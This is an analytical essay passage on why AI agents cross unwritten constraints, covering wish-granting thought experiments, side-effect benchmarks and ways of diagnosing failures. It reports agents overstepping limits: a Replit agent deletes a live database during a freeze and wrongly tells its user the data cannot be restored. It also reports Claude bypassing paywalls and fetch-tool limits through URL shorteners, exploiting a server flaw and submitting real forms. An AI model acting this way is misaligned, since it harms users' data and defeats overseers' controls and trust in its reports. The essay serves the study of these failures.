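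The assumptions also suggest two remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the goal refers to the full state of the world, as an impact penalty does, or if they keep revising the goal while the system works. Their model describes a system that optimises without limit, so it is a reason for caution about powerful optimisers, not an estimate of the harm today's agents do.

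### Tests on language-model agents

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller models. In a text adventure game, this reduced an agent's avoidable ethical violations from about 21% of steps to 13% without lowering its reward.

Other systems use simpler versions of reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to undo. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, and the same tool can safely rename one file and overwrite another.

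*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in office work without any formula for impact. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, plus a few bookkeeping changes. They counted every other change as collateral damage:

collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

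This resembles Klassen and colleagues' count of fluents, but with a longer list of permitted changes. It also works like a persistence default about permission, because anything not on the list should stay as it is.

Eleven models attempted every task once. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous, such as forwarding Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The agent was supposed to ask, so any change was a violation, but the run still counted as successful because there was no goal to fail. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate across all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and stronger models have appeared since.

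Better prediction would not have prevented many of these changes. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also added a comment to the company's internal ticket. These agents almost certainly foresaw that the ticket would then contain the comment. They presumably added it because it looked helpful, and some users would have welcomed it. Three people from outside the research team reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they were too divided to reach a clear majority on some others.

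Telling agents to confirm changes before making them reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in three models, but their success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Checking changes against a list of authorised ones would lower success rates less, but someone has to write the list. The researchers wrote one for each of the 47 templates behind their tasks, whereas someone who asks an agent to answer an email normally doesn't.

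## Can common sense supply the constraints nobody wrote down?

People do not write lists of permitted changes for each other either. Someone who asks a colleague to answer a customer's email relies on the colleague's common sense not to promise the customer a free year of service. A limit like this, which the person giving the task assumes without stating, is an unwritten constraint. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, so they might be able to supply such limits themselves. But an agent can know about a limit and still cross it, and solving the frame problem would not prevent that.

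### A wish for a rescue

Stories about badly worded wishes are much older than computers. *AIs as Modern Genies* gives the examples of Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until it flooded the house. In 2007 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a modern version called the Outcome Pump, a device that grants wishes without understanding them.

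The device contains a small time machine. Its owner sets a probability, for each possible outcome, that the device will reset time and let events run again. If it resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general:

final probability ∝ ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

Suppose a fire has trapped the owner's elderly mother in a building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the wish as specified because it moves her far from the centre.

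Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose firefighters ordinarily have a 10% chance of carrying her to the pavement, the explosion has a one-in-a-million chance, and the device never resets after the explosion. If it resets 99% of the time after the ordinary rescue, the rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. If it resets 99.99999% of the time, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. A badly specified wish is most dangerous when something pursues it hard enough to bring about outcomes that would otherwise almost never happen. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, the damage came from a system that went on optimising.

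The owner could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The owner also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue terrifies her and whether the family dog survives. The list of exceptions keeps growing, like the list of penalties for the robot that might break a vase. A human rescuer needs no such list, because it would never occur to them to blow up the building. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the values that led the person to make it.

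### The argument over GPT-4

By 2023 GPT-4 could explain why blowing up the building was a terrible idea. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this was a reason to worry less. He was writing about researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system can fail to do what people intend because its instructions don't capture their intentions, or because it doesn't pursue those intentions even when the instructions do.
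2. MIRI's researchers expected both problems to be hard.
3. GPT-4 can usually tell good outcomes from bad ones, and it generally does what people mean instead of what they literally wrote.
4. So capturing people's intentions has turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers expected.

For the second step, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the sorcerer's apprentice. In the Mickey Mouse version Soares used, a broom floods the room because its instructions omit most of what Mickey cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

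He argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. A system that understood values but lied about them, or kept quiet, would be much less useful. He did not think that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the point of the story. He said he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because the system's goals had to include all of it, and predicting people's approval does not put it there. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but does not fail for lack of them.

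MIRI's own writings show that Barnett is right that specification was one of the fears, and that Yudkowsky is right that it was not the only one. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a formal specification could match people's intentions poorly, which is the worry Barnett describes. But MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, says in a single passage that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible and that a system clever enough to work them out must still be built to pursue them.

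The consequences for today's systems matter more than who predicted what. One commenter on Barnett's post noted that a developer could now write a very short program that asks GPT-4 what is good. Another replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would make a powerful AI safe. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a stranger knows nothing about the situation and takes minutes to answer, while a language model that runs an agent already has the situation in its context window.

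Knowledge may also improve more reliably than motives, because a system with false beliefs about people makes bad predictions, and training on those predictions corrects it. But a system that cares too little about people may still predict them well, so nothing corrects it unless its developers notice and train against its behaviour. Developers do train models to behave well, and another commenter thought that the models of 2023 did care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted whether this would last in new situations, under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal.

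### The alien actress

Zack Davis (not the Davis who evaluated Cyc) presents the dispute as a short play, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*. Its optimist, Simplicia, points to robots that use a language model to interpret requests. If someone mentions a spill and asks for help, the model turns the request into finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it over. She calls such a system a statistical mirror of human common sense, very different from a machine that searches every possible plan for the highest-scoring one.

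Doomimir, the pessimist, answers with the analogy of a captured alien forced to act in a play. A clever alien could learn to deliver an obedient character's lines perfectly, but this would be poor evidence that she was obedient herself.

Simplicia replies that an alien has its own goals before it learns its lines, whereas a network acquires everything from training. She mentions a small network that researchers trained on 80% of the possible sums in a form of arithmetic with 59 numbers. The network could have given any answers to the other 20%, but it had learned a general method and got them right. Doomimir is not persuaded, partly because he expects a powerful enough planner to fool any person or language model that judges its plans.

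Readers found weaknesses on both sides. Simplicia's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4 agrees to let a user shut it down, but one reader objected that the user only types a sentence about shutting it down and never tries to do it. Another reader objected that Doomimir's use of the alien actress assumes what he needs to show, that something with its own goals is hiding behind the characters a model can play. In a later instalment, *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir still denies that we can learn much about more advanced systems from the success of current methods.

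The objection about shutdown applies to most evidence from 2023. A chatbot that recommends a safe way to rescue somebody shows knowledge of the constraint, but it had no opportunity to break it. Agents do have that opportunity, so their actions are better evidence of how far their knowledge guides them.

### Four causes of the same mistake

Suppose an agent renames "settings.yaml" during a deployment freeze. There are at least four possible explanations.

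| Cause | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know about the constraint | Nothing it had learned or read mentioned a freeze | Telling it about the freeze |
| It did not bring the constraint to mind | It read the notice an hour earlier and did not use it | Reminding it just before it acted |
| It had a false belief about the situation | It thought the freeze had ended yesterday | Checking the date on the notice |
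| It gave the constraint too little weight | It noted that the freeze was in force and went ahead | Different training, or software that blocks the change |

Ignorance of the freeze resembles the qualification problem, because nobody told the agent about a condition its action depended on. Failing to think of the notice is the relevance problem, and a false belief about the date often results from a persistence default that failed. Better information, or better selection of it, would help in all three cases, but not when an agent has the right facts in front of it and acts anyway. Even a complete solution to the frame problem would not prevent that kind of failure.

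A log of the agent's actions would look much the same in every row. To tell the causes apart, researchers can return to the moment before the mistake and change one thing at a time. If the agent can't name the constraint when asked, it probably didn't know it. If a reminder stops the agent from renaming the file, it probably wasn't considering the constraint. If correcting the date stops it, the false belief caused the mistake. An agent that names the constraint, has the date right and still renames the file is giving the freeze too little weight.

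These tests can mislead, because a reminder of the freeze also suggests that somebody cares about it, which may make the agent take it more seriously. The causes can also combine. An agent that training has pushed hard towards finishing its task may not look for reasons to stop, or may too readily accept a belief that lets it continue. Anthropic's replays of the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, which had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, suggested that both a false belief and too little concern for harm contributed.

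### What agents' mistakes suggest

When an agent breaks a limit that nearly everyone shares, ignorance is now an unlikely explanation. Any leading model can explain why an agent should not delete a customer's records to save disk space. Ignorance is much more likely when a rule belongs to one team or a request has two reasonable readings, like the one to forward Alice's email.

Failing to consider a constraint seems common. The agents in SafeActBench were far better at judging a proposed action than at preparing for one themselves. They evidently knew enough to recognise a missing condition, but often didn't use that knowledge until asked.

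In 2025 Erfan Shayegani and colleagues studied a related fault in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They called it blind goal-directedness, meaning a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks of three types:

- Some look harmless until the agent considers what is on the screen.
- Some are ambiguous, so the agent has to make assumptions.
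- Some have contradictory or impossible goals, such as making a computer safer by turning off its firewall.

Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed the fault in 80.8% of cases on average. A language model did the marking and agreed with human markers about 94% of the time. Instructions to be more careful reduced the fault but did not remove it. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out the fault, so the 80.8% doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models are also now old.

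The average also mixes several causes, which the researchers' descriptions of individual failures help to separate. Some agents focused on how to carry out a task without considering whether they should, which looks like failing to bring a constraint to mind. Others justified a doubtful action by saying that the user had requested it, so they had evidently thought of the problem but given it too little weight. In a third group, the agents' actions did not match their written reasoning. An agent might recognise a danger and then do the dangerous thing, either because it gave the danger little weight or because its reasoning had little influence on its action.

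More recent tests suggest that such behaviour is becoming less common but depends heavily on the circumstances. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the model had to continue from text already placed in its response, it behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's monitoring, however, fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs circumvented a restriction. That could still mean nearly 100 in every million, and a company's agents may produce millions of outputs.

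The newer model probably improved because it is more likely to recall at the right moment that deleting other people's work is bad, or to act on that knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 had surely learned this already, so the improvement probably doesn't come from better common sense.

### A deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit broke an explicit instruction to make no further changes. Its user, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with it. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

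The agent had received the constraint in writing, but the public evidence does not establish why the agent did not follow it. The instruction may have been so far back in a long conversation that it had little influence, or the agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable copy. The agent may also have taken the instruction into account but treated repairing a fault as more important.

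The agent's explanation was that it had seen empty results and panicked. But it generated this explanation afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and people often write about panic when they explain a terrible mistake, so the explanation may have little to do with the cause. Replaying the session with a reminder placed just before the deletion would have been more informative.

Replit's remedy did not depend on the cause. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could not reach the application's customer data. The company also planned a mode that would let the agent discuss changes without making them.

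### Getting around an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways its developers had not intended. They fall into four groups:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
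- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get past limits in the tool it used to fetch pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

The unintended behaviours that Anthropic reported in evaluations of Claude matter here because the tasks were ordinary. According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the main examples came from work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Most fit a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

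Calling an agent persistent describes what it does when it meets an obstacle, but not why. A request for payment is a fairly clear sign that the owner of the data wants to be paid, and a capable model knows this. If Claude understood the request and bypassed it anyway, it gave too little weight to the owner's wishes. But Claude might have believed that the exercise permitted the workaround, or that the form it submitted was a mock-up. An agent could also treat a limit in its tools as a fault to repair, since programmers work around faulty tools every day.

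Anthropic thought that some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. This suggests that the model lacked knowledge or held a false belief in those cases, though stating a boundary can also make a model give more weight to a limit it already suspected. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic does not expect clear wording to be enough, because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

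Persistence is also useful. An agent that gave up at the first error message would have stopped searching for the script that mentions "settings". Training that rewards completed tasks will tend to encourage both this useful persistence and the kind that crosses limits, unless it also penalises crossing them. Anthropic noted that even in the more serious break-ins, the models were always trying to solve their assigned exercises. Their behaviour resembled Yudkowsky's device more than the alien actress, because they pursued the goal they were given with too little regard for everything else.

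### Values that go out of date

An agent that thinks of every constraint and respects it might still have the wrong constraints. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fail to fit the world, because a widely used AI system changes the world it operates in. He calls this the "extended frame problem". The other two obstacles he describes are that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, and that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale.

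One of his examples is transparency. Suppose developers train a model to be transparent, by which they mean that it explains its reasoning clearly. The model gets so good at this that it can give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean either a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the training never distinguished them. More ratings from people won't help if the raters cannot tell the two apart.

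An assistant might learn to get a user's approval before doing anything important. If, after months of friendly conversation, the user approves things they would once have refused, the assistant may have influenced their judgement, even though it got explicit approval every time.

These difficulties are real, but the name stretches the original term a long way. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to predict what an action leaves unchanged. Someone could predict every effect of the friendly assistant, including the user's growing trust, and still not know whether the user's approval counts as consent. The difficulties more closely resemble stale beliefs, because a rule that suited the world when somebody wrote it no longer does, and the relevance problem, because a distinction that used to make no difference now matters. But the hard part is deciding what people should want from the assistant now, and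 no account of persistence or relevance would settle that.

The examples also depend on treating values as definitions. Spizzirri thinks the distinction between clear and faithful explanations did not exist when developers trained the system. But people have always given convincing reasons that were not their real ones, and salespeople have long befriended customers before asking them to sign. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about both, so it may be able to apply an old distinction to a new case, as a person would, even if its developers never thought of it. The argument is stronger against a short formula or a fixed reward than against everything a model has learned about honesty.

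People face the same problem. Photography changed what privacy required, and older laws did not fit. Societies revise such laws after somebody complains, which suggests that developers could revise a model's training too. Spizzirri anticipates this and replies that continual updating only produces "a moving trap", because each revision is open to the same objections.

Spizzirri is more hopeful about systems that develop values through interaction, as children do, because these could revise their concepts as well as their rules. But such a system would also have to keep catching up with a world that it changes. If we accept this lag in children and legislatures, it is hard to see why it should count against retraining. Speed is the stronger concern, because millions of people may use a system before anyone notices that a rule no longer fits. Spizzirri acknowledges that values developed through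 interaction might diverge from people's, and that checking them would be at least as hard.

### The missing information about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture all harm. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the correct classification of every situation as harmful or not, and let I be the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone would be about whether a random situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The central claim is:

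I(O; I) < H(O)

Young proposes the ratio I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of safety. A specification that removes no uncertainty scores 0, and one that removes all of it would score 1. If people's classifications of 1,000 medical emergencies had an entropy of 0.8 bits, and a system's specification removed 0.4 bits of that uncertainty, the ratio would be 0.5.

The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, and Young's theorem adds that the two can never be equal. In outlining a proof, Young argues that harm is "external" to the specification and so must contain information that the specification lacks. But this assumes the conclusion. What counts as harm in the six-square room depends on people, who are outside any specification, yet the rule "don't break the vase" captures all of it if the vase is the only thing they care about. If "external" means "not completely captured", the theorem is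 true by definition.

Real life has far more to care about than one vase, so complete specifications of harm are probably out of reach anyway. Young's better argument for this is that the word has several meanings. One person may think first of physical injury, another of distress and a third of lost money. Young measures this spread with another entropy:

H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

Here P(m) is the probability that someone has meaning m in mind. If the three meanings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is about 1.5 bits. If everyone meant the same thing, it would be zero. In an emergency room, minimising harm might mean treating one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. Even a perfect prediction of what will happen to all six does not settle which choice is right.

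Even so, falling short of perfection may not matter much. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful, and a specification misclassifies one in 1,000 harmful actions and one in 1,000 harmless ones. The ratio is then about 0.98. It would be the same whether the mistakes all led to scratched walls or all led to deleted databases, because information theory measures how uncertain a classification is, not how bad the consequences are.

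Young considers the objection that doctors manage without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in more fields, and don't start out with human values. These are good reasons to demand more of AI systems than of doctors, but they aren't part of the theorem, which would apply just as well to a hospital's instructions to its staff. Hospitals deal with gaps in those instructions by employing people who can recognise most harms without a definition, and by limiting what each of them may do alone. Young similarly concludes that developers should design systems to act safely when their specifications are incomplete.

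### Asking, undoing and limiting

The simplest way to fill a gap in an instruction is to ask. An agent that finds a "service.yaml" already in place can ask whether to overwrite it. Asking works best when the agent knows it lacks a fact. It helps little when the agent never thinks of the freeze, or is wrongly confident that the freeze has ended. Questions also become less useful as they multiply, because someone who gets 50 approval requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, which is close to Spizzirri's worry about consent.

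Making actions reversible helps whatever the cause of a mistake. Lemkin lost much less than he might have because an earlier copy of his database survived. Impact measures are meant to give agents a general preference for actions they can undo, but a backup is easier to arrange and does not depend on the agent's preferences. However, a backup cannot recall a sent email or undo the disclosure of its contents.

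Narrow permissions also work when the cause of the problem is unknown. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection cannot submit a form on a real website, whether it misunderstands the form or doesn't care. But it also cannot do useful work on the web.

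However, a permission is also a specification, so it can have gaps. For example, limits on Claude's page-fetching tool did not stop it from reaching pages through shortened URLs. The limits were presumably meant to control which pages Claude could reach, but the software enforced something slightly narrower. Disconnecting an agent from the internet completely leaves fewer gaps than a list of allowed addresses, but it also makes the agent less useful.

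OpenAI has moved towards relying on its models' judgement, reasoning that more capable models need it in situations their instructions don't cover. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent. Models should treat instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

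A model with good judgement may understand why a person made a request, but Yudkowsky thought that whatever grants a wish safely must also share the values behind it. Relying on judgement makes sense for constraints that nobody could list, because a leading model's common sense covers far more situations than any document. But judgement protects people only if it controls what the agent does, and a model's good answers could not settle that part of the 2023 dispute.

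Judgement is also harder to check than a rule. Anyone can count how often an agent deletes a live database without asking, but counting how often it shows poor judgement requires somebody to judge each case. Outside reviewers who looked at the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* could not reach a clear majority on some of them. For actions like deleting a database, where a single mistake can do serious damage, a firm rule is worth having even if the agent's judgement is usually better.
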